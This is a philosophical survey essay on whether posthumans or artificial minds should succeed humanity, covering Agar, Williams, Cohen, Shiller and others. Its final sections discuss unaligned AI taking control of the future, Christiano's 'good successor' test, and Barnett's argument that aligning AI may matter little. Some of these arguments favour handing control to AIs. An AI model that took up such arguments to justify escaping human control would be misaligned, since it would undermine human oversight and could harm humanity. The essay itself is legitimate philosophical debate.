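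Hughes and Bostrom (2007) answer Agar in separate letters in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*. Bostrom agrees that we have no general reason to defer to posthumans, since one of them could be brilliant and morally corrupt. He claims that if we look carefully at our own values, we will find some that we could fully satisfy only with posthuman capacities. Agar had called the elimination of horrible diseases a universal value and said that there is nothing "spookily posthuman" about reaching a ripe old age without getting cancer. Bostrom adds that cancer doesn't become desirable after seventy years. He says that if lethal diseases disappeared and other causes of death stayed constant, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years.

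This is a strong reply because it uses a value Agar accepts to justify a lifespan he rejects. In *Humanity's End*, Agar answers that people do want longer lives and greater abilities, but he fears that we would promote these values at the expense of others. He predicts, for instance, that people who didn't age would become extremely afraid of accidents because they would have so much more life to lose. If he is right, human values conflict over very long lives, and we would have to weigh a thousand years of health against having to live them cautiously.

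Agar published a rejoinder to the letters. Vaccari reports in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019) that Agar compared Bostrom to someone prepared to buy a house "sight unseen". Agar accepts that Bach's Mass in B Minor may be among the values of a music lover who has never heard it. But he argues that posthumans with a keen sense of smell might savour the scent of dog excrement, and that this gives us no reason to count the scent among our values now or to engineer children who would love it.

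These examples differ in the same way as the two versions of Maria. The music lover only has to hear the Mass, whereas we would probably need a new taste as well as a new nose to enjoy the excrement. In *Humanity's End*, Agar considers a drunk woman deciding whether to drive home. To find out what she values, we should ask what she would want if she were sober and well informed, not what a posthuman would want in her place. Sobering up restores her own judgment. A much larger memory is harder to classify, since it neither restores a lost ability nor simply gives her a new taste.

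Lewis's theory doesn't settle the matter. He says his definition raises the question of who "we" are. He denies that the theory implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admits that "it comes too close for comfort". If "we" are present-day humans, a posthuman's enjoyment is evidence about our values only so far as the posthuman still has our dispositions. That brings Bostrom surprisingly close to Agar, since both would then judge posthuman life by the psychology of present humans, though they disagree about how much of it those humans would approve of.

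The other letter came from James Hughes, a sociologist and a leading transhumanist. Hughes thinks that he and Agar largely agree. In his view, people may value their humanness or not, but those who value mortality and human limits may not stop others from seeking longer and healthier lives. This is a sensible way for humans and posthumans to live together, but it leaves open whether something would be lost if everyone freely chose to become posthuman and nobody lived in a human way any more.

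Hughes then raises two problems for his own side. He asks when altering your own brain becomes equivalent to selling yourself into slavery, and whether it would be acceptable for some posthumans to remove all their fellow-feeling for humans, or for anyone. He wants our descendants to keep the capacity for solidarity and equality, even though this rules out some kinds of posthuman. So Hughes also thinks successors must keep certain traits, but he chooses them for their effects on how people treat one another, and a being of any species could have them.

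### Is species the right boundary?

The most damaging objection to Agar is that his argument assumes what it needs to prove. Blackford notes that having human values is different from valuing being human. Humans may even typically resent human limits and want to overcome them, in which case human standards could favour radical enhancement. Agar can answer by pointing to the particular goods he says radical enhancement would destroy. But then the case against enhancement depends on whether those goods matter to us and whether we would lose them, and the claim about species adds very little.

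Blackford also doubts that radical enhancement would create a new species. People who didn't age might socialize and marry mostly among themselves, like the rich in Hollywood, without cutting themselves off from the rest of the human population. Agar's main objections to extreme longevity are that it would make us fearful, weaken our attachments and threaten our identities, but all of this could happen to people who still had children with ordinary humans. Conversely, a group whose chromosomes engineers had rearranged could be a separate species and still value everything we do.

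Humans also differ among themselves in what they value. Blackford accepts that people nearly everywhere care about the survival of their societies, love their kin and feel some empathy for strangers. Beyond that, he finds so much variation between and within cultures that some conflicts of values look permanent. He suggests that Agar would do better to appeal to whatever values Agar and his readers share.

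Bronstein suggests that Agar could avoid this problem by defining a species, for his purposes, as a group engaged in a common act of social reproduction, which presumably includes bringing up children in a shared culture. Humans don't do this with chimpanzees, but they might with some posthumans. This definition fits Agar's worries about children and relationships much better than one based on interbreeding. It might also include an artificial mind that had grown up among us, so a defender of the revised view could no longer object to artificial successors just because they weren't biologically human.

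Agar's psychological predictions could be right even without his claim about species. The reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* calls much of the psychology speculation. Thousands of young people already risk decades of life for excitement, so it isn't obvious that people with centuries ahead of them would be timid. Agar also doubts that human memory could sustain a person's identity for more than 200 years, but an enhancement might strengthen memory too. These objections are reasonable, but they don't show that his predictions are false.

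The reviewer has a similar doubt about Agar's comparison with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a 1956 film in which aliens take over sleeping humans. The victims keep their memories but lose the capacity for love and ambition, and are sure they are better off. Americans at the time thought of communists in much the same way, and southern segregationists feared that racial integration would destroy what they valued. People have therefore felt this kind of alarm about changes we now welcome, though we judge those changes by values that the changes helped to form.

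### Can an unknown be a reason?

Andrés Vaccari mainly criticizes Bostrom. Vaccari argues that we can say posthuman life would be better than ours only if we can compare the two, which requires being able to think of posthumans as beings like us who share enough of our values. But Bostrom suggests that some posthuman values may be beyond our understanding. Vaccari replies that unknown values can't be a reason to think posthuman life would be better.

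Vaccari adds that nobody could work out the benefits of a posthuman world. It would be the combined result of countless choices by people with different ideals, so it isn't clear what we would be agreeing to. Greater capacities also don't reliably make lives better. In an example he takes from Allen Buchanan and colleagues, a woman called Cynthia has unusual empathy and emotional intelligence. She could have been a kind social worker, but she uses her gifts to sell nonexistent properties to vulnerable retired people. And if the space of possible lives is as large as Bostrom says, it includes lives with gills, wings or eyes that see the whole electromagnetic spectrum, and its size gives us no reason to choose one of these over another.

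Vaccari applies the same reasoning to pessimists. If we can't understand posthuman life well enough to call it better, we can't call it worse either, so we can't reject enhancement on the grounds that posthuman life would be appalling. This is also a problem for Agar's precautionary argument, at least where it depends on what very different beings would value.

The claim that an unknown can't be a reason seems too strong. Vaccari himself says that he could agree to go kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, because he can understand the reasons for it: it is safe, it will be fun and he likes flying. We understand some of the reasons for becoming posthuman in the same way. Bostrom's healthy 170-year-old has friends, makes art and helps people in trouble, and we can see the appeal of this without imagining her inner life in detail. The objection is much stronger against values unconnected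 to anything we already care about.

Maria could also have indirect evidence about the thirty-hour piece. Suppose a friend who has always agreed with her about music has now had his memory enlarged. If he still agrees with her about all the music they can both follow, and says the long piece is wonderful, she has some reason to think she would love it too. If he has also lost interest in Bach and in his own children, his recommendation is much weaker evidence. Its strength depends on how far his mind has moved from hers, and finding out whether the two of them could still have children together would not help her judge that.

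The same is true of successors. The enhanced descendants are a separate species by the definition Agar uses, but they want love, children and difficult work, so we can fairly easily believe that we would want to want much of what their lives contain. The wireheads belong to our species, so the first premise of Agar's argument doesn't apply to them, though he would surely not prefer them. The alien AIs are the hardest to judge. To become perfectly acquainted with their projects, we might have to change so much that our approval would no longer show what we value now. To say whether those projects are values for us, we would first have to decide how much a person can change and still count as an idealised version of herself.

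## The view that loyalty to humanity is reason enough

Some philosophers think that humans may favour humanity, much as a mother may save her own son before a stranger's child without believing that he is the better child. They can admit that a neutral judge might prefer the successors and still side with humanity because it is ours. They don't have to argue that human nature is good, as Kass does, or that posthuman lives would lack something valuable, as Agar does.

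### Williams's human prejudice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defends this kind of loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*. He denies that anything is important from the point of view of the universe. Renaissance humanists thought humans mattered a great deal to the cosmos, and Bertrand Russell lamented how little we matter to such a vast one. Williams thinks people who despair in this way assume we have failed a test of cosmic importance, when no such test exists. Unless we meet other creatures whose opinion we could respect, human lives can matter only from our own point of view. When we put humans first, we need only mean that they are more important to us.

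Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this speciesism and compare it to racism and sexism. "He's one of us" is no reason to give a man a job if "us" means white people. Williams answers that when racists have had to justify themselves, they have usually added some further claim, such as a falsehood about the intelligence of black people, whereas "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason by itself. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like.

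Singer asks instead whether an individual is a person, meaning a being with properties such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why these properties should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, we value human beings too. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the argument relies again on the idea of cosmic importance.

Williams is also suspicious of the ideal observer, an imaginary figure who takes in all the world's suffering impartially and whom some utilitarians use to correct our biases. He thinks that taking in all that suffering would be unendurable, and that anyone who really acted on it would annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that the observer would take in the world's happiness too. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies on Williams's behalf that the happiness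 would be little consolation to a mind anything like ours. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the observer would rank outcomes wrongly. A doctor can decide which earthquake victims need help first without feeling everyone's pain.

### Aliens who think we should go

Williams ends with a science-fiction story. Benevolent aliens, who have been much more successful than we have at running peaceful societies, arrive on Earth. They have found that too much attachment to one's species or culture is destabilising, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate on principle, while others organise under the banner "Defend humanity".

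The resisters are appealing to loyalty to their species. Williams takes the story mainly to show that this is an ethical idea we already have. We rarely need to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

Williams then makes the case harder by supposing that the aliens are fair-minded, know our history well, and conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He doesn't claim that they would be right, or that the collaborators would have to agree with them. But he doesn't see how collaborators who hesitated could be sure that their hesitation wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

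Singer, whom Grau quotes, answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would find no alternative to removing us, but he would accept the verdict if that were true. Savulescu says instead that self-interest could justify resistance even where morality didn't. Grau points out that this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether people who reject the human prejudice could resist on moral grounds.

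Defenders of this view might be able to appeal to rights. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet heading for Earth that plans to kill all humans and take our resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. Alexander expects even people who are relaxed about AI replacing us to say that we should defeat the aliens if we could do it with a microbe or a computer virus. He also thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans.

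But Alexander's explanation is that the basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which side is superior. Aliens could have these rights too, and could appeal to them if we invaded their planet. So our wish to defeat the fleet is poor evidence that we owe humanity a special loyalty. Williams himself regards a violent invasion as the easy case.

An appeal to rights is also much weaker against successors who arrive peacefully as the last humans die of old age, since they kill nobody. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI didn't want to replace us by force. Someone who thinks even a peaceful replacement would be a loss needs a reason to keep humanity going, as well as a reason not to kill people.

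### Keeping what we already have

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered one such reason. He defended a conservative attitude to value, a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value" even when we could replace it with something better. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu illustrate the idea in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (2016) with the Great Pyramid of Giza. Suppose we could build a more beautiful pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one and building on its site. Cohen's view gives us a reason to keep the old one.

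Cohen called this "particular valuing". We care about a particular pyramid, and not only about how much beauty there is in the world. He contrasted it with "personal valuing", which depends on someone's relationship to a thing. A family might keep a barely usable dining table because a much-loved relative built it, though nobody else would have reason to want it.

He thought we have reasons of both kinds to preserve human beings, because they are valuable creatures and because "they are us". He would not even want to remove all our bad features, such as envy, partly because he saw them as part of what makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. But he accepted that a large enough gain could justify a replacement. In that case, it would be fitting to celebrate the new thing and mourn the old one.

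Pugh and colleagues raise the worry that this is only status quo bias, a preference for whatever happens to exist. If the alien AIs had already replaced us, they should presumably keep their own civilisation under Cohen's principle and not bring back humans, even if humans were better. Cohen could accept this, because he never meant the principle to show that humans are the best successors to themselves. But then he can't use it to persuade a neutral judge that a world of alien AIs would be worse than ours.

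Humanity also differs from the pyramid in that the pyramid will stand for a long time if we leave it alone, whereas every human now alive will die whether or not successors come. So we could conserve humanity only as something that outlasts its members. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) contrasts two reasons for doing this. We might want to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived, or we might think that humanity has final value (value for its own sake) and that the right response is to try to sustain it.

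Happy posthumans would add to the number of happy lives just as happy humans would, so only the second reason could favour humans in particular. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, groups Johann Frick's view with Cohen's. He also observes that billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them.

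It is less clear whether posthumans would count as those others. According to Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*, Frick ends his paper by asking what the survival of humanity means but gives no positive answer. She doubts that most people, when pressed, think humanity is simply all the humans now alive. It seems more like a corporate entity independent of its members. A football club can replace all its players and move to a new stadium without ceasing to exist. If humanity is like that, the enhanced descendants might be its latest members, and someone who accepted everything Frick says about final value could welcome them.

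The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial, and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but he expects them eventually to favour ending the species, which would leave our descendants with a difficult and possibly tragic conflict. If he is right, a defender of humanity's survival has to consider whether partiality to humanity is justified.

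### Is it only a prejudice?

In an essay that Grau quotes at length, Savulescu argues that Williams has not shown any moral difference between the human prejudice and racism. Racists happen to have offered bad reasons for their attitudes, but they could have treated race as a basic reason that needs no support. And we have never had to justify favouring humans simply because nobody else on Earth could ask us to.

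Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked in practice, and that Williams admitted loyalty to humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference. This is a fair reading of Williams, but Grau concedes a lot to Savulescu by adopting it, because a defender of human loyalty then needs another argument that such loyalty isn't a prejudice.

Savulescu also changes the story of the burning building so that the human beings inside are permanently unconscious. Far fewer of us would then think we should send all the help we could, which suggests we had assumed the victims in the original story were persons. Grau answers with the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead, though they have no self-awareness or rationality. This may show that being human matters to us apart from being a person, or only that we respect those who used to be persons.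 Either way, the unconscious humans seem to have a much weaker claim on us than Williams's example suggested.

Savulescu also complains that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends only on who can breed with whom or how someone's chromosomes are arranged. He asks us to imagine finding out that half the population is based on silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much. Grau agrees, but says this shows only that the biologist's concept of a species doesn't matter. Williams needs the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics and would include our silicon neighbours. This seems right, but it also makes the human prejudice less useful against artificial successors, since an artificial mind that had lived among us for long enough might also come to count as human in that sense.

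The deepest disagreement is about where reasons come from. Savulescu objects that if our reasons depend on what we care about, then nothing limits what we can have reason to do, and parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that, on Williams's view, we have reason to do whatever we could decide to do by deliberating soundly from our present motives, and such parents might well come to care if they thought carefully. If there are also reasons that don't depend on our motives, one of them could be a reason to care about humanity.

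Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, also defends Williams against Savulescu and tries to explain why accounts like Williams's seem so misguided to transhumanists. Grau credits Patrone with a more detailed defence of Williams's account of reasons, and says she too denies that Williams relies on a simple biological concept.

These replies make Williams's view more plausible, but a racist might deliberate carefully and still care about race. Looking at what we share with other humans helps explain why loyalty to humanity is better than loyalty to a race.

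### How much partiality can humanity claim?

Savulescu later helped develop a better argument for the side he had criticised. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), he, Guy Kahane and Jonathan Pugh ask why we may favour our families but not our race or sex. They suggest that reasonable partiality depends on a valuable relationship.

They borrow an account of such relationships from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who looks at whether people share a history and whether they produced something good together. Two former SS soldiers share a history, but it is an evil one and doesn't justify loyalty between them. A perfect replica of a man's wife would have all her good qualities, but he would have no history with the replica. Most people from the same country never meet, but together they may have created something as valuable as a national health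 service, which could justify a weaker kind of partiality.

Humanity might pass this test too. Only humans have taken part in the history in which our species developed the capacities that set us apart from other animals. That history also produced science, art and terrible things, and Pugh and colleagues think the good outweighs the bad. But they note that the philosophers John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, who defend partiality in other cases, are sceptical about partiality for humanity.

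Pugh and colleagues use two more burning-building cases to judge how strong this partiality is. If you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien who is a person, they think you should save the alien. If both are persons, they think you may save the human. Partiality to humanity works here as a tie-breaker. In the other paper, Kahane and colleagues think that if we had to choose between saving humanity and saving an objectively more valuable alien civilisation, we could permissibly save humanity, at least up to a point. This is a much stronger claim, since a tie-breaker can't justify choosing the less valuable side.

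The paper then tests partiality as an objection to human enhancement. Its advantage is that an opponent of enhancement can admit that enhanced people would be happier or cleverer and still have a reason not to create them. Even a weak reason might be enough, because nobody is harmed by never coming into existence.

But many enhancements are compatible with loyalty to humanity. Improvements within the normal human range are unlikely to cut us off from our shared history. Life extension seems to protect what we value in being human, since aging takes away many of the capacities we care about. Moral enhancement could help us cooperate on our common projects. It might even be required if it were the only way to stop a small group from destroying everyone with biological weapons, because the value of persons outweighs partiality.

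The remaining objection is to sudden changes that would make people posthuman. Even a very large change could be acceptable if it happened gradually. Kahane and colleagues compare this to personal identity. On some theories, an old woman is the same person as a young girl whose life she can't remember, as long as a chain of overlapping memories and desires connects them. In the same way, a series of small changes could connect us to descendants who are very unlike us. The objection therefore wouldn't rule out Bostrom's slow and voluntary path to posthumanity, even though opponents of that path hoped it would.

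### Loyalty in the debate about AI

Nina Panickssery applies the comparison with family to AI in *Why I am not a successionist*. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, whether as the ruler of the future or as its main bearer of value. Panickssery agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but she objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind. She likewise prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits, and would not sterilise or kill them so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

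Like Kahane and colleagues, she accepts very gradual improvement, as long as each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it. She contrasts our evolution from chimps with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She might even accept descendants who had evolved inside a computer simulation, if it were free of errors and every ancestor in it had lived a full life. This concession is important because such descendants would always have been software.

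Sterilising or killing people is wrong even if they aren't your relatives, so the family example doesn't isolate loyalty well. Bostrom rejects replacing six billion people with six billion similar ones, and he doesn't appeal to loyalty to do so. A better test would be whether you would mind if your family chose to have no more children and a kinder family moved into the house. Many people would mind, and Panickssery can say that this preference needs no further defence.

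A commenter on Panickssery's essay questions whether it matters that such a preference is, in her phrase, hardwired by biology. The commenter has a hardwired urge to hurt opponents and works hard to suppress it, so a person can have a drive without endorsing it. Panickssery could reply that she does endorse her love for her family. But people also love adopted children and friends, and the commenter thinks we might one day create beings who evoke even more love than humans do.

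In a recent parable against successionism, you are enjoying a walk in a forest when a stranger offers to replace the trees with plastic ones and the birds with drones. You say that you like how real plants grow, smell and rustle in the wind. The stranger promises plastic plants that do all of this even more, and calls your attachment to real ones backward. The parable is a warning against thinking that we can list what we love about something and then safely replace it with whatever scores highest on the list. It also supports a right to have goals simply because they are yours, without first proving that they are best.

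Critics reply that plastic trees are an unfairly bad replacement. They imagine a forest with trees as tall as redwoods, natural handholds for climbing, glowing mushrooms to light the paths at night, no mosquitoes, and wolves that never attack people. Loggers have already cut down nearly all the original forest in the eastern United States, so someone who loves forests might welcome a big change. A person can therefore be attached to a thing and still want to improve it. But someone who loves one particular wood, where she walked with her father, might still refuse to exchange it for the better one, and Cohen had that sort of attachment in mind.

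A more serious problem with the right to one's own goals is that everyone else would have it too. The founders of an AI company could refuse to listen to arguments against their work because building powerful AI is their goal. The AI they built could then claim the whole future for itself. If each party is entitled to pursue what it wants, humanity may well lose.

Defenders can answer that the right to favour one's own has limits. You may prefer your own children, but you may not endanger your neighbour's children to help them, and an AI company that risked everybody's lives would be overstepping a similar limit. This answer works against recklessness and force. However, like Alexander's argument, it depends on rights that belong to everyone, and humans might gradually lose control of the future without anyone violating those rights. Loyalty would then give humans a reason to resist, but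 it would give the founders no reason to stop if they were loyal to something other than humanity.

### What are we loyal to?

People who agree that we should be loyal to humanity may still disagree about which successors to accept. The loyalty could be to our genes, to our culture, to everyone who shares in our history, or to minds that want and feel as we do.

| Successor | Genes | Culture | Shared history | Psychology |
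|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced descendants | Mostly | Probably | Yes, if change is gradual | Yes |
| Elated descendants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if their preferences stay intact |
| Alien AIs | No | Only if they adopt it | At most as our creations | No |
| Wireheads | Yes | No | By descent only | No |
| Unconscious AIs | No | Records and science, but no enjoyment | At most as our creations | No |

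Loyalty to genes would favour the wireheads over the alien AIs, and perhaps even over enhanced descendants with heavily edited genomes. Few people would accept this. A family that adopts a child doesn't think its line has ended, and most parents would be more upset if their children stopped caring about anything than if their grandchildren had some artificial genes.

Culture seems closer to what we care about. But the unconscious AIs could store every symphony and finish our physics, and it is hard to see them as carrying on our culture if none of them could enjoy the music or be curious about the physics.

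Shared history explains why a descendant could matter more to us than a similar stranger, and Kahane and colleagues base loyalty to humanity on it. But suppose each generation stimulates its pleasure centres slightly more than the last and wants slightly less, and every generation approves of the next. After enough generations, everyone is a wirehead. No step is sudden and the chain of descent is unbroken, so the change appears to pass both their test and Panickssery's. They could object that wireheads no longer produce the goods that made our history worth being loyal to, but then we would be judging successors by what they do and care about, as well as by where they came from.

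If our loyalty is to human psychology, we owe none to the wireheads, however gradually they arrive. But we would then have to be equally loyal to a mind built yesterday with all our hopes and feelings, and Hurka's replica of the wife suggests that this is a mistake. Anyone unhappy with both the wireheads and the newly built mind must want successors who come from us and resemble us in what they want and feel.

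## The view that better successors may take humanity's place

Some philosophers think that if artificial minds could live much better lives than ours, it would be good to let them take humanity's place, and rather selfish to stop them. They think loyalty to humanity shouldn't decide whether we are replaced.

### Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should eventually let our species die out so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the resources we would have used. His argument goes roughly like this:

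1. We will be able to build artificial minds that are like natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways we choose.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out our vices and frailties.
3. If we can make future generations much better off at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if that changes who they are.
4. Artificial creatures could live much better lives than humans on the same resources, and replacing ourselves with them need not cost us much.
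5. So once we can design such creatures, we should replace ourselves with them.

The first step covers consciousness, so these creatures could fall in love, doubt themselves and write novels. The second relies on the fact that evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy. That is why we age, want things we can't have and treat each other cruelly, and an engineer wouldn't need to copy those traits.

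Shiller defends the third step by comparing it with something most people already accept, that we shouldn't make ourselves richer by doing far greater damage to later generations. Suppose we go on burning coal. This affects who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually the people in the hotter world will be ones who would never have existed if we had stopped. If their lives are worth living, the coal hasn't made any of them worse off, but most of us still think it is wrong to burn it. Shiller concludes that we have a reason to prefer futures with more well-being, whoever is in them, and that this is also a reason to bring about a much better future when we can. He adds that nearly every policy does some harm in the far future, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

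Someone could accept the argument about coal and still reject the conclusion. We might owe later generations a decent life, with enough food and a tolerable climate, without owing them the best possible life. In that case, we would wrong nobody by choosing a future of ordinary, fairly happy humans, even if artificial creatures could have been happier.

Shiller proposes replacing humanity without killing or coercing anyone. People might have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation might be much smaller than the one before, with the final humans having their artificial offspring for company. He says this would be good and decent, but not whether we would have a duty to do it. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

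Shiller answers three objections. The first, which Kass also raises, is that our limits give our lives depth. Shiller agrees that good lives contain struggle, but he thinks evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. He adds that we could design successors who die, or who look for love and usually fail to find it, if that turned out to be best for them. The second objection is that we should improve humans instead. He replies that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing our bodies, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and land. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that a few small communities of humans would be enough to preserve that contribution.

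The reply about improving humans is the weakest because it depends on a forecast about whether medicine or AI will advance faster, and it gives no reason to prefer artificial successors to enhanced descendants if both could live equally well on the same resources. The reply about diversity changes the proposal, because if some humans remain, the argument is about how much of the world they should have rather than extinction.

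Critics can reject the argument at any of its first four steps.

| Step | Who might reject it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Artificial minds can have everything that matters | Pearce | Digital computers can't have unified minds |
| 2. We can leave out our faults | Kass, and people who think value is fragile | Good traits may depend on bad ones, or we may leave out something essential by mistake |
| 3. We should make future generations much better off | People who think we owe them only a decent life, or very little | A happy enough human future wrongs nobody |
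| 4. Their lives would be better, at a low cost to us | Agar and Cohen | Their lives may lack value by our standards, or we may lose something we can't replace |

Shiller accepts that we could reject his conclusion and infer that one of his assumptions is false. But he warns against relying only on the claim that artificial minds are impossible. A critic who does so hasn't explained why replacement would be wrong if such minds were possible, and might have to accept Shiller's conclusion when the science improves.

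### Would our own lives still have a point?

Two thought experiments by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler give us a reason to doubt that we would lose little by being replaced. John Danaher describes them in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. In the first, you will live a long and normal life, but thirty days after your death a catastrophe will destroy everyone else. In the second, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler expects most of us to despair in both cases. For example, it would be hard to spend forty years working on a cure for cancer if you knew nobody would be alive to benefit from it.

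Scheffler concludes that the meaning of much of what we do depends on other people living after us. He calls these later lives the collective afterlife. If he is right, dying out could be very bad for the last few generations, even if nobody harms them.

Danaher thinks artificial offspring could prevent this. In the infertility case, everyone you love lives out a normal life and you still despair, so the despair can't come only from losing people close to you. Danaher says we need later beings who live roughly as we do, share many of our values, and build on our knowledge, art and traditions, but they don't have to share our genes. Robots like Data, the android in *Star Trek* who builds himself a daughter, would be enough. They might even be better than human children at keeping our projects going, because they would be less vulnerable to disease.

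Danaher's conclusion is more modest than Shiller's. He says we have a reason to create such offspring if we care about living meaningful lives, but he doesn't claim we have an overriding duty to, and we could still have ordinary children as well. His reason is that creating them would make our own lives more meaningful now, whereas Shiller wants to create them for the sake of the lives they would have.

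The two things Danaher wants from these successors are in some tension. The cancer researcher needs later people to get cancer, because robots who never fall ill have no use for her cure. Such robots would continue the work of a novelist or a physicist, but they might not continue that of a nurse or a cook. In reply to a similar worry, Danaher says we should weigh what these beings lack against what they could achieve, including projects that are too hard for us. That may satisfy someone who cares about finishing physics, but it would be less of a comfort to someone whose life's work was feeding people.

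Danaher also briefly answers the worry that robots might feel nothing. He says we can't observe anyone else's consciousness, so we have to infer it from behaviour, and we can do the same with robots. But our evidence about other people also includes the fact that they have brains like ours and came into the world in the same way. A machine that has learned from billions of human sentences might talk about pain because people do, whether or not it feels any.

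Even if he is right about consciousness, this argument does not support replacement by the alien AIs, which care about none of our projects. They would be alive after us, but a composer who learned they were coming might feel much the same as if she had learned of the catastrophe.

### Which successors would do?

Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten begins with two stories. In one, AIs with recognisable hopes and dreams settle the galaxy, remember us fondly and make art that would puzzle us as much as *Ulysses* would puzzle a caveman. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone, turns the galaxy into paperclips and erases the records of human history. Alexander expects something in between and tries to say what would make that outcome acceptable.

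He wants the successors to be conscious, separate individuals, and he is most willing to accept those who don't take over by force. He also hopes they will have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would come with almost any goal, since even a machine built to make paperclips has to study physics. Others could easily disappear. Art may come mostly from our wish to impress one another, and music may be a side effect of how our brains happen to work, so a mind built solely for one purpose might have neither.

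Alexander doesn't think we can avoid the problem by merging with AI, because he expects the human part of a cyborg to eventually stop adding anything, as happened in chess. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a human and a chess engine together could beat an engine alone, but after that the human no longer helped.

The case for having many individuals is less clear. Much of what we value, such as love and argument, happens between people, and a single mind would have nobody to love or argue with. But one enormous mind that wrote music and wondered about mathematics doesn't seem worthless. A future with only one mind may therefore be worse than one with many, but still good.

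In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors. He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its human operators want, and unaligned if it has aims of its own. He counts an unaligned AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. This test is demanding because, if extinction has zero value, a good successor must produce at least 90% of the value we would expect from an aligned AI.

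As *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* explains, Christiano separates the question of whether an AI is a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters in its own right, from the question of whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. People often confuse the two. A young child's welfare matters, but we don't give the child an adult's authority. Similarly, we should treat a conscious AI kindly, but it doesn't follow that we should give it control of the galaxy.

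Christiano thinks an AI's preferences matter much more than its experience, because its preferences determine what happens to everything else. A single contented mind would add very little value to a universe it had filled with paperclips. He also doubts that valuable experiences would arise as a side effect of unrelated goals, since nobody would be trying to produce them. And he worries about our sympathy, because companies will be able to build AIs that are very good at seeming lovable, and people who hesitate to put them in charge may look like monsters.

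He does think some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his example, we simulate the evolution of life on Earth, restarting it until a civilisation appears. When its members are slightly less advanced than we are, we show them the real world and give them control of it. They run on computers, so they can think much faster than we can and are harder to wipe out. Because they evolved much as we did, we have little reason to expect them to be worse than we are.

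If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and get one from another, and everyone would avoid a 10% chance of extinction. A selfish civilisation could accept a world and never give one up. But we could watch the simulated people first and release them only if they would do the same for others in our position. They couldn't easily fake this, because they wouldn't know they were in a simulation.

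Christiano admits that this is a wildly impractical way to build an AI. He uses it to show that a good successor doesn't have to obey us or come from us. One reader objected that the simulated people are acceptable only because they share some of our values, such as fairness, and so are aligned with us. That seems right if "aligned" means having good values. But then the values are what matter, and we could look for them in other kinds of AI that we might be able to build.

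Christiano still prefers aligned AI, because staying in control would let us decide later whether to give most of the universe to strange new minds, while handing it over now may be irreversible. He sees a good unaligned successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too hard. He guessed that such a successor's flourishing might recover a quarter of the value lost by building unaligned AI, but thought that further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

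### Might AI do no worse than we would?

Matthew Barnett is more hopeful about unaligned AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he evaluates it using total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, regardless of whose it is. On this view, if unaligned AIs are conscious, satisfying their preferences matters as much as satisfying ours. So a total utilitarian has no obvious reason to care whether AIs share our preferences.

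Barnett considers two replies. The first is that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious than unaligned ones. He sees little reason to believe this, since developers will probably train both on similar human data. The second is that aligned AIs would share our wish to fill the universe with happy beings, but few of us have that wish. Most people want comfort for themselves and their families, and when they breed animals in large numbers, it is usually for food. Many also want to leave nature alone, even where a utilitarian would rather build computers full of happy minds. Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of aligning AI with human preferences is very uncertain and might be close to neutral.

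Christiano compared unaligned AI to an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space maximising something like profit. Barnett replies that members of such a civilisation could still enjoy their work. A person's desire for a luxury watch is also rather arbitrary, but getting one can still be good for him.

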